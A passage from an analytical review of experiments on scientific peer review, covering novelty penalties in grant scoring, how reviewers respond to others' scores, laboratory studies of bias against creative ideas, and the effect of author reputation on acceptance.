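| Main controls | −2.67 | 0.64 |
| Main controls and intellectual distance | −2.80 | 0.64 |
| Main controls and more detail on the applicant's record | −3.10 | 0.89 |

The adjusted estimates use only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the researchers had the necessary information only for applicants from the host university.

Detecting a novelty penalty requires some adjustment for quality. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the results in the table support a real penalty. If novel proposals scored badly only because they were weaker in other ways, controlling for those weaknesses should have shrunk the difference, but it grew. The controls also explain nearly as much of the variation in scores as a separate variable for each proposal would, which they say leaves little variation for an unmeasured cause to explain.

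However, the adjusted estimate rests on less evidence than it appears to. Its 689 scores cover only about 49 proposals, at 14 scores each, and every score for a given proposal has the same value for novelty. The controls include separate variables for individual keywords, of which a proposal has about 12 on average. So many controls leave little to compare among so few proposals, which may also be why the controls explain so much. Some of the model's other estimates look strange. Each extra publication by the applicant is associated with a score 0.15 points lower, although reviewers could not see who the applicant was, and having an introductory section is associated with a score 1.85 points higher.

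Funders also act on unadjusted scores, which were only slightly lower on average for the most novel proposals. If the adjustments are right, novel proposals had other attractive features that offset most of the penalty.

Only the most novel fifth of proposals were marked down, so the evidence for a penalty may come from only about ten proposals. At low levels of novelty, scores rose as novelty increased, which makes sense because a proposal that adds nothing new has little to contribute. The estimate of −2.67 assumes a straight line from the least to the most novel proposal, so it is a poor guide to how any particular proposal was scored.

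An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), presented the novelty penalty as the main finding. The researchers wrote that reviewers "uniformly and systematically" gave lower scores as novelty increased. They estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about 7 places out of 150. By 2016 they had made intellectual distance their main finding and attributed the penalty to the most novel proposals.

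### Three explanations for the scores

Boudreau and colleagues considered whether self-interest, uncertainty or the limits of expert judgment could explain both results.

Scores rose steadily with a proposal's distance from the reviewer's own work. Nearly every reviewer showed this tendency, and it did not differ measurably by seniority or gender. This is evidence against reviewers promoting their own field or marking down rivals out of self-interest, because some should then have responded to closeness much more strongly than others, or responded only when a proposal was very close to their own work.

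The researchers also checked whether close experts were especially hard on novel proposals, which could most threaten their own work. They found no significant effect, but the estimate was imprecise (−0.38, with a standard error of 1.06), so the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction.

Reviewers who knew less about a proposal's topic gave higher scores, and the spread of scores did not change detectably with either the reviewer's distance from the topic or the proposal's novelty. These results don't fit the explanation that the scores reflected uncertainty. Less knowledgeable reviewers' scores should have been more spread out if they were making larger errors in both directions, and lower if they were taking points off for being unsure.

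The argument that averaging puts novel proposals at a disadvantage assumes that they divide reviewers more than other proposals do. The study of 49 journals found no such effect for novel submissions, but grant reviewers might have behaved differently because they have no results to look at. At the medical school, the spread of scores was no wider for novel proposals either. If there was a penalty, it came from generally lower scores, not from a few hostile reviewers dragging down the average.

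Boudreau and colleagues prefer an explanation based on bounded rationality, in which people have limited knowledge and attention and rely on mental shortcuts. Specialists notice more about a proposal in their own field, and much of what they notice is flaws. When a proposal goes beyond existing knowledge, experts have to judge it with mental models built for other problems, so they may misunderstand it. This account fits all the results, but the experiment did not test it directly, because nobody recorded which flaws the reviewers noticed or what they misunderstood. The researchers favour it mainly because the alternatives explained the results less well.

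They also accept that a dislike of unknown odds could explain the lower scores for novelty, but they argue that it should also have made distant reviewers score lower, which it did not.

More importantly, they concede that very novel work may be worth less on average, in which case the reviewers were right. They reply that novel projects should then also have received more varied scores, since their results are thought to vary more. But projects can have unpredictable results without dividing reviewers. If five reviewers all think that a project has a 10% chance of a breakthrough and will otherwise produce nothing, they might all give it a 4. Because the researchers did not track the projects' outcomes, they cannot tell whether the penalty was a mistake or the statistical discrimination described in the base-rate example.

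### What reviewers do with one another's scores

The medical-school reviewers worked alone, but many panels share and discuss scores. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested the effect of sharing scores in two further competitions run by a US medical school. In the 2017 competition, 277 reviewers assessed 47 short proposals for applying computation to health problems, with prizes of up to $1,000. In the 2018 competition, 92 reviewers assessed 50 proposals on the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body, for awards of up to $50,000.

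After scoring a proposal, reviewers saw a range of scores that the researchers had made up but attributed to other reviewers. They could then revise their own scores. In 2017 the range was two or three points above or below the reviewer's own score. In 2018 it was 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 on a nine-point scale, regardless of the reviewer's own score. A small control group saw only their own scores again, and none of them changed their scores.

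Compared with reviewers who saw a range that included their own score, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Lane and colleagues call this a negativity bias.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the two groups differed in their initial scores. Reviewers who had given very high scores could never see higher ones, and reviewers who had given very low scores could never see lower ones. Lane and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 430 reviews in the middle of the scale, which could have received either treatment.

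| Reviews compared | After lower scores | After higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| Middle scores only | −0.63 | +0.56 |
| Middle scores, adjusted for the original score | −0.66 | +0.50 |
| Middle scores, comparing each reviewer's own reviews | −0.91 | +0.51 |

The cut is larger than the rise in every row, but the gap is only 0.06 points in the second row, compared with 0.31 for all reviews. The last row has a larger gap, though it excludes everyone who reviewed only one proposal and has standard errors of about 0.16. The experiments therefore give good evidence that reviewers move towards their colleagues' scores, and weaker evidence that they move down more readily than up.

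Reviewers' comments in 2018 offer some support for the bias. When reviewers had seen scores lower than their own, 85% of their comments were about the proposal itself, such as its methods or likely impact, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after matching scores. Reviewers who had seen lower scores often went back and found more weaknesses. Those who had seen matching or higher scores more often wrote that they were confident in their original judgment.

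To check whether this would matter in practice, Lane and colleagues looked at 160 reviews in which the invented range happened to include the other reviewers' real average. Reviewers lowered 40 of these scores, raised 14 and left 106 unchanged. The revisions would have replaced 4 of the 10 winners in the first competition and 2 of the 5 in the second. They also brought the reviewers' scores closer together, which is an improvement only if the new scores were more accurate.

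Lane and colleagues conclude that sharing scores favours conservative proposals, meaning those with few weaknesses. They did not measure the proposals' novelty or research risk, so their result implies a novelty penalty only if novel proposals have more visible weaknesses. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The reviewers also saw only numbers, whereas in a real discussion a supporter could explain why a supposed weakness does not matter.

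### Do scientists want to fund divisive proposals?

Even if sharing scores encourages caution, a funder could still back proposals that divide its reviewers. *Choose Your Moments* describes an experiment in which 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants acted as the funder. For each real NIH project, they saw the title, 30 invented reviewer scores, and the average and spread of those scores, and they could open the abstract. They ranked four projects at a time in the order they would fund them.

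The average score mattered most. If it rose by one standard deviation, the chance that a participant would choose the project rose by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. Participants also had a mild preference for disagreement in the scores. A one-standard-deviation rise in the variance added 1.8 percentage points, and participants would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in return for an increase of 1 in the variance.

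Participants did not give extra weight to negative reviews. Changing a middling score to the worst possible one hurt a project about as much as changing it to the best possible one helped. This seems to conflict with the negativity bias that Lane and colleagues found, but they studied people revising their own judgments, while these participants were weighing other people's scores. Participants also did not favor projects that split reviewers into two opposed camps, which are the projects golden tickets are designed for.

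Participants whose own research was closer to a project had a stronger preference for disagreement among its reviewers. Among participants one standard deviation closer than usual, the preference for variance in scores was 16% as strong as the preference for a high average score. It was 10% as strong among typical participants and almost zero among those one standard deviation further away. Closeness had this effect only among people who said they always opened the abstracts, which suggests that the effect depended on understanding the project. Specialists may therefore score proposals harshly themselves but be more willing to support one that other reviewers disagree about.

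A second experiment, with 250 other researchers, tested the effect of budget size. Participants chose four projects out of ten and then learned that the budget would cover only three. The project they dropped tended to have more divided scores than the ones they kept. When they could add a fifth project instead, they did not favour those with divided scores. This fits the common complaint that tight budgets make funders cautious, but does not suggest that funders would take more risks with larger budgets.

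When the researchers applied the participants' preferences to four sets of scores, about 5% of funding decisions changed, or 10% when they used the closer specialists' preferences. But all these choices were hypothetical, and only 9% of the scientists contacted took part fully. A larger problem with using the results to remedy a novelty penalty is that novel proposals at the medical school did not get more divided scores than others, so a funder that rewarded disagreement would not necessarily fund more novel work.

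A stronger test would fund real projects under different rules and track their results. *Choose Your Moments* notes that in 2023 Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were running a related experiment on funding rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

### Research risk with novelty held constant

Reviewers may object to the risk of a novel proposal rather than its novelty. The experiment by Gallo and Schmaling comes closest to separating the two. In it, 605 reviewers read short statements like those an assigned reviewer presents to an NIH panel. Each reviewer scored one statement about a proposal with no weaknesses and one about a riskier proposal, which had an investigator with little experience of leading research, a lack of pilot studies, or both. All the statements described the hypotheses as novel in the same words, so novelty could not explain a difference in scores. The experiment found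 that risks predicted scores more strongly than strengths did.

In *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, a conference abstract on the same experiment, Gallo and Schmaling report that risk greatly raised the odds of a worse score. The odds were 15 times higher for the inexperienced investigator, 22 times higher for the lack of pilot studies and 36 times higher for both. These estimates are very imprecise, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 66 for the investigator alone. The researchers also designed the statements to produce a gap, writing the first to earn a 1 or 2 on the NIH scale, where 1 is best, and the riskier ones to earn between 3 and 5. They checked this with 25 reviewers beforehand.

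Reviewers' innovation ratings were more closely related to their overall scores when a proposal had no weaknesses than when it was risky. Reviewers seem to give credit for novelty mainly when they have no other concerns. If so, many novel proposals would lose that credit, because pilot data are harder to get for an idea that nobody has tried. Reviewers who scored high on openness to experience, which the researchers used as a stand-in for risk tolerance, did not give measurably higher scores.

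No statement described a conventional hypothesis, so the experiment cannot show whether novelty itself lowers scores. The medical-school data give a hint, because Boudreau and colleagues found in their 2012 version that doubts about feasibility could account for only a minority of the novelty penalty. Most of the penalty, if it was real, must have had another cause.

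## Laboratory experiments on judging creative ideas

The medical-school experiment could not show why reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores. Psychologists have looked for causes in experiments that control what people feel, or what they know about other people's opinions, before they judge an idea. The participants are mostly students or members of the public, and they judge products, films and performances, so the experiments can show that a cause is possible but not that it operates in scientific review.

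### Uncertainty and the bias against creativity

*The Bias Against Creativity* (Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, 2010; published in *Psychological Science* in 2012) tries to explain why organizations that ask for creative ideas often reject them. It argues that people may have negative associations with creativity that they don't admit to, because they dislike uncertainty and nobody can be sure a new idea will work.

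The first experiment had 73 participants. The researchers made 28 of them uncertain by telling them they might receive extra pay through a lottery. The other 45 heard nothing about a lottery.

Everyone then took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to detect attitudes that people don't report. Participants press a left or right key to sort words that appear on a screen one at a time. In one round, words about creativity ("novel", "original") share a key with unpleasant words ("vomit", "poison"), and words about practicality ("functional", "useful") share the other key with pleasant words ("sunshine", "cake"). In another round, the pairings are reversed. If a participant sorts faster when creativity shares a key with unpleasant words, researchers infer that the participant associates creativity with unpleasant things.

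The score is the difference between a participant's average response times in the two kinds of round, divided by the standard deviation of their response times. Someone who takes 900 milliseconds when creativity is paired with pleasant words and 800 when it is paired with unpleasant ones, with a standard deviation of 250, scores 100/250 = 0.4. A positive score means a preference for practicality over creativity, so the test can't distinguish a dislike of creativity from a liking for practicality.

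Participants who expected a lottery scored 0.15 on average, and the others scored −0.23. The two groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked directly about their attitudes, and participants on average rated both creativity and practicality positively.

In the second experiment, 70 undergraduates wrote an essay arguing that every problem has only one correct solution, which was meant to make them less tolerant of uncertainty. Another 70 argued that every problem has more than one. The one-solution group scored 0.07 on the implicit test and the other group scored −0.16. Both groups then rated the creativity of a running shoe that uses nanotechnology to adjust its fabric thickness, cooling the foot and reducing blisters. The one-solution group rated it 5.06 out of 7 and the other group rated it 5.76, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations.

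Participants rated how creative the shoe was, not whether a company should make it, so none of them had to accept or reject an idea, although the paper's subtitle says that people "reject" creative ideas. Grant reviewers who behaved the same way would give a novel proposal a low mark for innovation because they failed to notice its novelty, which is different from penalizing it for being novel. Participants also did not rate a conventional product, so the one-solution essay may have made them harsher about any product. The shoe had seemed practical to the 36 students who rated it in a pretest (5.85 for practicality and 5.82 for creativity), whereas reviewers of novel proposals often doubt that the research will work.

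The data only weakly support the idea that uncertainty lowers ratings by activating a hidden bias. In an analysis that also controlled for openness to experience and stated attitudes, adjusting for implicit scores reduced the gap in the shoe's ratings from 0.64 to 0.56, so about seven-eighths of the gap did not depend on the measured bias. Participants who reported more uncertainty about the idea did not show more implicit bias (correlation −0.13) or rate the shoe lower (−0.01).

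### Replication and criticism of the implicit test

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments. The closest study is a conceptual replication, which tests the same theory by a different method. In *Why Reject Creative Ideas?*, Lee, Chang and Choi (2017) showed each of 192 students in South Korea one of three film clips. A horror film scene was meant to cause fear, which psychologists associate with uncertainty. A news report on child abuse was meant to cause anger, and a wedding scene was meant to cause happiness. Psychologists associate both of these emotions with certainty. The students then took a similar implicit test.

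| Experiment | Condition | Participants | Average implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues, first | Lottery | 28 | +0.15 |
| | No lottery | 45 | −0.23 |
| Mueller and colleagues, second | "Only one correct solution" | 70 | +0.07 |
| | "More than one correct solution" | 70 | −0.16 |
| Lee and colleagues | Fear | 65 | +0.08 |
| | Anger | 66 | −0.15 |
| | Happiness | 61 | −0.20 |

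The results are consistent across the three experiments, but "bias against creativity" is a strong description of them. Based on the reported standard deviations, each of the three positive averages is only about 1.5 standard errors above zero. Pooled, they average 0.08, which is about 2.4 standard errors above zero. The four negative averages are each about three standard errors below zero. The results more clearly show that people usually have an implicit preference for creativity, which disappears when they are uncertain or afraid.

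The students who had seen the frightening clip also gave lower creativity ratings to two ideas, driverless cars that communicate with one another and roads that generate electricity from footsteps. The gap was about half a standard deviation. As in the earlier experiments, there was no conventional idea for comparison. There was also no group in a neutral mood, so fear may have lowered the ratings or anger and happiness may have raised them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the frightened students felt more uncertain.

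The implicit association test is controversial. Schimmack argues that researchers use it widely without evidence that it measures what they claim or that it predicts behaviour. He mainly criticises its use to measure differences between individuals. This criticism applies less to comparisons of average scores between randomly assigned groups, because errors in individual scores largely cancel out. But the claim that hidden bias explains the lower ratings depends on individual scores. And if the test doesn't measure attitudes, the difference between groups is hard to interpret.

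Studies that track hand movements avoid some of these problems. Reis, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The innovation bias*, recorded the path of a computer mouse as people chose between two pictures or phrases. If the path to one option bends towards the other, the researchers infer that the rejected option attracts the participant. They report that earlier experiments of this kind found a pull towards traditional ideas, even when people chose creative ones.

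In their own four preregistered experiments, with 272 participants in total, they found the reverse for new products. When people chose between an ordinary and a self-driving car, or between the products in similar pairs, their movements bent towards the newer product. The effect was large in every experiment, at 0.74 to 1.02 standard deviations. People were also more attracted to a horse-drawn carriage than to an ordinary car, so the attraction may be to anything unfamiliar.

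Reis and colleagues suggest that an idea still feels uncertain, while there is already some evidence that a finished product works. If they are right, novelty should count against work more in ex ante review than in ex post review. But they did not present the same innovation as both an idea and a finished product, which would have been a more direct test.

One other laboratory has also found that implicit attitudes shift away from creativity, using fear instead of a lottery or an essay. There is much less evidence that this shift leads people to reject good ideas.

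### How disagreement can count against new ideas

Johnson and Proudfoot (2024) argued that novel ideas can lose support even if nobody dislikes novelty, because people disagree more about the value of novel ideas and others then treat that disagreement as a bad sign.

They tested this in five studies. In the first, which Erman describes in *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial*, 1,927 people online rated the novelty of business pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*. The researchers then asked another 1,000 people how valuable the 250 most novel and 250 least novel pitches were. Judgments of the novel pitches varied more. The University of Utah, where Johnson works, reports that another study used 523 audience evaluations of films that premiered at Sundance between 2015 and 2022. According to Nautilus, the materials also included abstract art and unusual sandwiches, and the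 researchers measured people's willingness to invest in novel ideas.

"People interpret disagreement as risk," Johnson says in *The fate of novel ideas* (2024). Suppose five reviewers give one proposal a 6 each and give another 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Both average 6, but a funder that reads the spread as risk would choose the first. If novel proposals usually get the wider spread, they will usually lose to proposals with the same average score.

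For scientific review, the evidence goes against both parts of this explanation. Neither the grant reviewers at the medical school nor the reviewers for the 49 journals disagreed measurably more about novel work. In *Choose Your Moments*, biomedical researchers slightly preferred projects with more divided scores, at least when the choice was hypothetical.

The findings on disagreement may differ for several reasons. Johnson and Proudfoot compared the most and least novel of a large set of pitches, which makes a difference easier to detect than comparing pitches across the whole range would. They also asked people how novel the pitches seemed, while the medical-school study counted new keyword pairs, a measure that may miss much of what reviewers find unfamiliar. The two settings may also really differ. Members of the public judging a strange business idea may each compare it with something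 different, whereas scientists in a field have similar training and know much of the same earlier work. Johnson advises people faced with conflicting reviews to rely on those that use the most relevant points of comparison, which specialist reviewers may already share.

### Who can predict which circus acts will succeed?

None of these experiments could show whether the judges were wrong about an idea, because they did not compare the judgments with a later outcome. Berg (2016) made that comparison in a field study of the circus industry. Circus professionals watched videos of new acts and predicted how well each would do with audiences. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports a sample of 339 professionals from 43 countries who created acts, managed or did both. Another 150 participants had no connection to the circus. *Who Judges Creative Ideas Well... and Who Doesn't* (Roberto,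 2016) reports that the predictions were tested against the reactions of more than 13,000 audience members.

Circus creators predicted the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers did, but they overestimated their own. CU Management, a trade magazine, reports that much of the creators' advantage came from seeing value in novel acts. Quartz's *The best judge of your ideas isn’t your boss—it’s your co-workers* reports that managers did no better than people from outside the circus.

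Berg's explanation is that creators regularly practise divergent thinking, exploring many possible solutions, while managers mostly practise convergent thinking, looking for the answer that is correct by accepted standards. But people choose their own careers, so the managers in the circus data may have been worse judges to begin with. Berg therefore added a laboratory experiment on the effects of the two roles.

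The outsiders were members of the public predicting what the public would like, so they could do fairly well by asking themselves whether they enjoyed an act. A layperson has no similar shortcut for judging whether a new theory of adsorption is correct. Popularity is also a poor test of a scientific idea. Polanyi's theory was unpopular for decades, and by that test the experts who dismissed it would have counted as good forecasters during that time.

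### From students and circus performers to scientists

Students' ratings of creativity may have little to do with scientific value. In *The Relation of Scientific Creativity and Evaluation of Scientific Impact*, university students, mostly in their first two years, rated high-impact studies as less creative than low-impact ones, though more rigorous and more useful. A mood that lowers students' creativity ratings might therefore not affect whether experts recognize important research.

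The experiments on uncertainty also created it with a lottery, an essay or a film clip unrelated to the idea, whereas a grant reviewer's uncertainty comes largely from the proposal, and a specialist can reduce it by examining the methods. Mueller and colleagues suggest that institutions may cause an aversion to creativity when they ask gatekeepers to find the single best idea. A panel that can fund only one proposal in ten has a similar task. But uncertainty poorly explained the scores at the medical school, where the reviewers who knew least about a topic gave the highest scores.

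Berg's findings are easier to apply to science, and in one respect they favour peer review. Most reviewers do research themselves, so they are more like the creators, who judged their colleagues' acts well, than like the managers. But in the Association for Psychological Science's *Who’s the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, Berg concludes that as people gain knowledge in their field, their ability to forecast the success of new ideas is likely to decline or, at best, stay the same.

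*Do you see what I see?* (2025) found, by contrast, that expertise helped people recognize and select novel ideas, but that being in a decision-maker role made them worse at both. Expertise also had less effect on which ideas people selected when they were in that role. Eleven months of data from an international firm's platform for employees' ideas supported the finding that expertise and role have opposite effects on selection. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the low scores that close experts gave at the medical school, because those experts were harsh on conventional proposals too. If the effect of the role extends to research, a scientist might see the promise in a colleague's unusual idea during a casual conversation and still pass over a similar one when serving on a panel.

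## Experiments on author reputation

NIH panels and reviewers for single-blind journals know whose work they are judging. Reputation probably influences them most when the work is hard to judge, as unconventional claims usually are. It may therefore determine which of these claims they take seriously.

### Reputation as information and as a barrier

An author's reputation partly reflects how often the author has been right. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 unconventional claims are correct, and the reviewer passes 80% of correct claims and 10% of wrong ones. Suppose well-known authors make 200 of the claims and are right 15% of the time, while unknown authors make the other 800 and are right 2.5% of the time.

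| | Well-known authors | Unknown authors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 30 | 20 |
| Correct claims that pass | 24 | 16 |
| Wrong claims that pass | 17 | 78 |
| Probability that a passing claim is correct | 0.59 | 0.17 |

A reviewer who accepts only claims that are more likely than not to be correct rejects all 135 passing claims if she cannot see names, as before. If she can see names, she accepts the 41 claims from well-known authors, 24 of which are correct. The unknown authors are no worse off, because she rejects their claims either way.

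Unknown authors with correct claims do lose from named review if correct claims are valuable enough. Suppose a reviewer gains 3 units by backing a correct claim and loses 1 by backing a wrong one. Without names, she should back all 135 claims, for a net gain of 40 × 3 − 95 = 25. With names, she should back only the 41 from well-known authors, for a net gain of 24 × 3 − 17 = 55. Seeing names more than doubles her gain, but she turns down 16 correct claims by unknown authors that she would have backed under blind review.

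The numbers are invented, and a reviewer who overestimates the difference between the two groups would rely too much on names. Eminent scientists also make mistakes, as Linus Pauling did when he rejected quasicrystals. Reviewers also have information besides names. Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that NIH reviewers' scores predicted results even after adjusting for applicants' records.

Reputation also depends on earlier reviews. A newcomer whose correct claims reviewers keep rejecting never builds the record that would make them take the next claim seriously. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown scientists too little, a pattern he called the Matthew effect.

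### One manuscript under two names

The clearest evidence that names change reviewers' judgments comes from an experiment with a single finance paper, reported in *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022). Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, wrote the paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some no name. Nobody had posted or presented the paper, so reviewers could not look up its authors.

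The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the names could not affect who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 18.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 24.8% | 9.9% |

Reviewers also agreed more readily that the paper's information was new and that its data supported its conclusions when they saw Smith's name than when they saw no name, and less readily when they saw Inoua's. Huber and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person improves how others judge everything that person does.

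Of the invited reviewers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith as the author, 30.7% when it named no one, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. But reviewers who knew the author was Inoua when they agreed were milder than those who found out later, and with them his disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. A journal that names the author in its invitations may therefore treat newcomers less harshly than the table suggests.

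The experiment used one paper and two author names with an extreme difference in fame. Some reviewers may also have reacted to the nationality or ethnicity they inferred from the names. The experiment cannot show which group of reviewers judged the paper correctly.

### Real submissions with and without names

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment on all the submissions to a computing conference on web search and data mining. The organisers randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, and only one group could see authors' names and affiliations. Nearly all of the 500 papers had two reviewers from each group.

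Showing reviewers the authors' names multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. "Famous" meant having at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the conference. For a paper with a 25% chance of a favourable score, showing a famous author's name would raise that chance to about 35%. The laureate's name had a larger effect in the finance experiment, where it multiplied the odds of avoiding a rejection by about 3.2 compared with no name.

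These estimates adjust for each paper's quality, as measured by the reviewers who could not see the authors' names. But two such reviewers agreed only weakly about a paper (correlation 0.38), so their average is a poor measure of quality. If famous authors write better papers, the adjustment would remove only part of the difference in quality, and the estimated effect of fame would include the rest.

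Reviewers also chose which papers they wanted to review, and those who could see authors' names preferred papers from top universities and companies. Someone who asked for a paper because she admired its author's earlier work would probably score it well. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the comparison. They also ended the experiment before reviewers discussed the papers, so it can't show how many decisions the names changed.

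Other experiments have had mixed results. As Tomkins and colleagues recount, Okike and colleagues sent reviewers a fabricated study attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and reviewers who saw the names judged it more favourably. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, found that reviewers who knew the authors' identities favoured papers with more senior co-authors. But *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021), in which 4,147 scientists rated abstracts with different countries and universities attached, found little effect. Reviewers learn less about an author from an affiliation than from a famous name, which may explain part of the difference.

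Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that reviewers' ratings of the same paper varied more under double-blind review, which hides authors' names. One possible reason is that reviewers who can see names share a bias toward famous authors and all raise their scores for them.

### Published papers resubmitted under unknown names

*Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (Peters and Ceci, 1982) is the best-known study of reputation in peer review and one of the hardest to interpret. Peters and Ceci took 12 published articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only 3 of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised a resubmission. The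 journals rejected eight of the nine articles that went through review, often for "serious methodological flaws".

Critics objected that these journals rejected about 80% of all submissions. If each of the nine articles had an 80% chance of rejection, the probability of at least eight rejections would be 9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8⁹, or about 44%, even without bias.

That calculation is too favorable to the journals, because they had already accepted these articles once. NeurIPS is a better comparison because it is about as selective, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. At that rate, the probability of at least eight rejections out of nine would be about 2%. But journals with two referees per paper may have been less consistent than NeurIPS. The articles had also aged, and referees may have found the results familiar without remembering where they had read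 them.

The study had no control group, so the eight rejections could reflect the new names, inconsistent reviewing or both. Critics suggested resubmitting some articles under equally prestigious names, which would show how many the journals rejected when the author's status stayed the same.

J. Scott Armstrong, who studied scientific publishing, used Peters and Ceci's study to complain about the treatment of new ideas as well. In Armstrong (1982), *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, he gave authors a sarcastic formula for getting published, which included not challenging existing beliefs and not obtaining surprising results. However, Peters and Ceci did not compare surprising articles with conventional ones.

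### Borderline papers at ICLR

Double-blind review often fails to hide who the authors are. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, reviews papers double-blind but lets authors post preprints under their own names before it decides. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied 10,416 submissions from 2019 to 2025 whose average scores were near the point at which ICLR accepts half of papers. Scores in this range don't determine the decision, so an area chair has to make it.

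At equal scores, area chairs accepted papers slightly less often if no author came from a top-25 computer science institution. The researchers split their data into two parts, and the gap was 0.5 percentage points in one and 1.6 in the other. The gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors were identifiable from a preprint before the decision, and 0.2 points for papers without such a preprint. Reviewers' scores showed no reliable gap.

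The evidence for the overall gap is weaker than it first appears. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the prestige labels among papers from the same year, they often got gaps as large as the real ones (p = 0.67 and 0.20). But in a later test of 5,486 new borderline papers from 2026, they found a gap of 2.8 points, which chance would rarely produce (p = 0.033). The pattern by rank is also odd, because institutions ranked 11th to 25th had an advantage of 1.7 points over those outside the top 25, while the top ten had an advantage of only 0.5.

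Even a real gap would not prove bias. Area chairs read the paper, the full reviews and the authors' replies, so they may notice merits that the average score misses. If papers from prestigious institutions have more of these merits, fair decisions would also produce a gap. The difference between papers with and without preprints makes this explanation less likely, since area chairs can see a paper's merits either way. But authors choose whether to post a preprint, and those who do may differ from those who don't in confidence, seniority or field.

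Ibrahim and colleagues therefore looked at what happened to the papers later. If area chairs held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, the papers they accepted from those authors should have turned out better than other accepted papers with the same scores. The same should have been true of rejected papers, because the higher standard would have excluded some good ones. The researchers tested this with citations, disruption, two measures of novelty and, for rejected papers, where they eventually appeared.

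They found no such pattern. Among papers with the same scores, those from less prestigious institutions received slightly fewer citations, by 0.07 standard deviations for accepted papers and about 0.10 for rejected ones. The citation measure adjusted for how widely cited the authors already were.

This null result does not rule out bias either, because prestige can attract citations and the adjustment may not remove all of that advantage. Suppose a higher standard made accepted papers from less prestigious institutions 5% better on average, while a prestigious affiliation brought 10% more citations to papers of the same quality. The better papers would still have fewer citations.

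Area chairs could also be using prestige accurately, like the reviewer who knows that well-known authors are right 15% of the time and unknown ones 2.5%. She can require the same minimum probability of being correct from everyone and still reject unknown authors more often. Double-blind review is meant to prevent this, but a test for whether unknown authors face a higher standard will not detect it. Ibrahim and colleagues think accurate use of prestige could plausibly explain their results, though they cannot show that any area chair knew or used an author's affiliation.

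### What enters a field after a star dies

A leading scientist's reputation may also keep rival ideas out of a field before any reviewer sees them. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin investigated this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by comparing the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with those of similar scientists who lived.

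After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield, while other scientists published about 8% more. These outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The researchers conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. They found little sign that most stars had kept others out by directly controlling grants or journals.

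This finding supports Stanford's concern about ideas that never reach a reviewer, but the study has no data on the ideas that outsiders abandoned while the star was alive. Some outsiders may have stayed away because they expected the star to reach the important results first, not because they expected reviewers to reject their work. High citation counts also don't prove that the newcomers were correct and the star was wrong.

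### Reputation and novelty together

None of these studies tests whether reputation changes the size of a novelty penalty. The finance experiment comes closest, because the author's name changed reviewers' opinions of how new the information was. But every reviewer read the same paper, so the experiment could not compare the name's effect on novel and conventional work. The ICLR study compared novelty between groups as a later outcome and did not examine it as a possible reason for rejection.

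Researchers could test the effect of reputation directly by sending reviewers novel and conventional manuscripts of similar quality, with a well-known name on some copies of each manuscript and an unknown name on others. Suppose reviewers rejected 20% of the conventional and 30% of the novel manuscripts under well-known names, but 40% and 70% of those under unknown names. The novelty penalty would be 10 percentage points for well-known names and 30 for unknown ones, which would show that reputation reduces the penalty.

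With 100 reports for each of the four combinations, about as many as in the finance experiment, the standard error of that 20-point difference would be about 9 points, so a smaller difference would be hard to detect. The test would also need many manuscripts of each kind, because with only one novel and one conventional paper, reviewers might be responding to some other difference between the two.

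## Records of funding decisions

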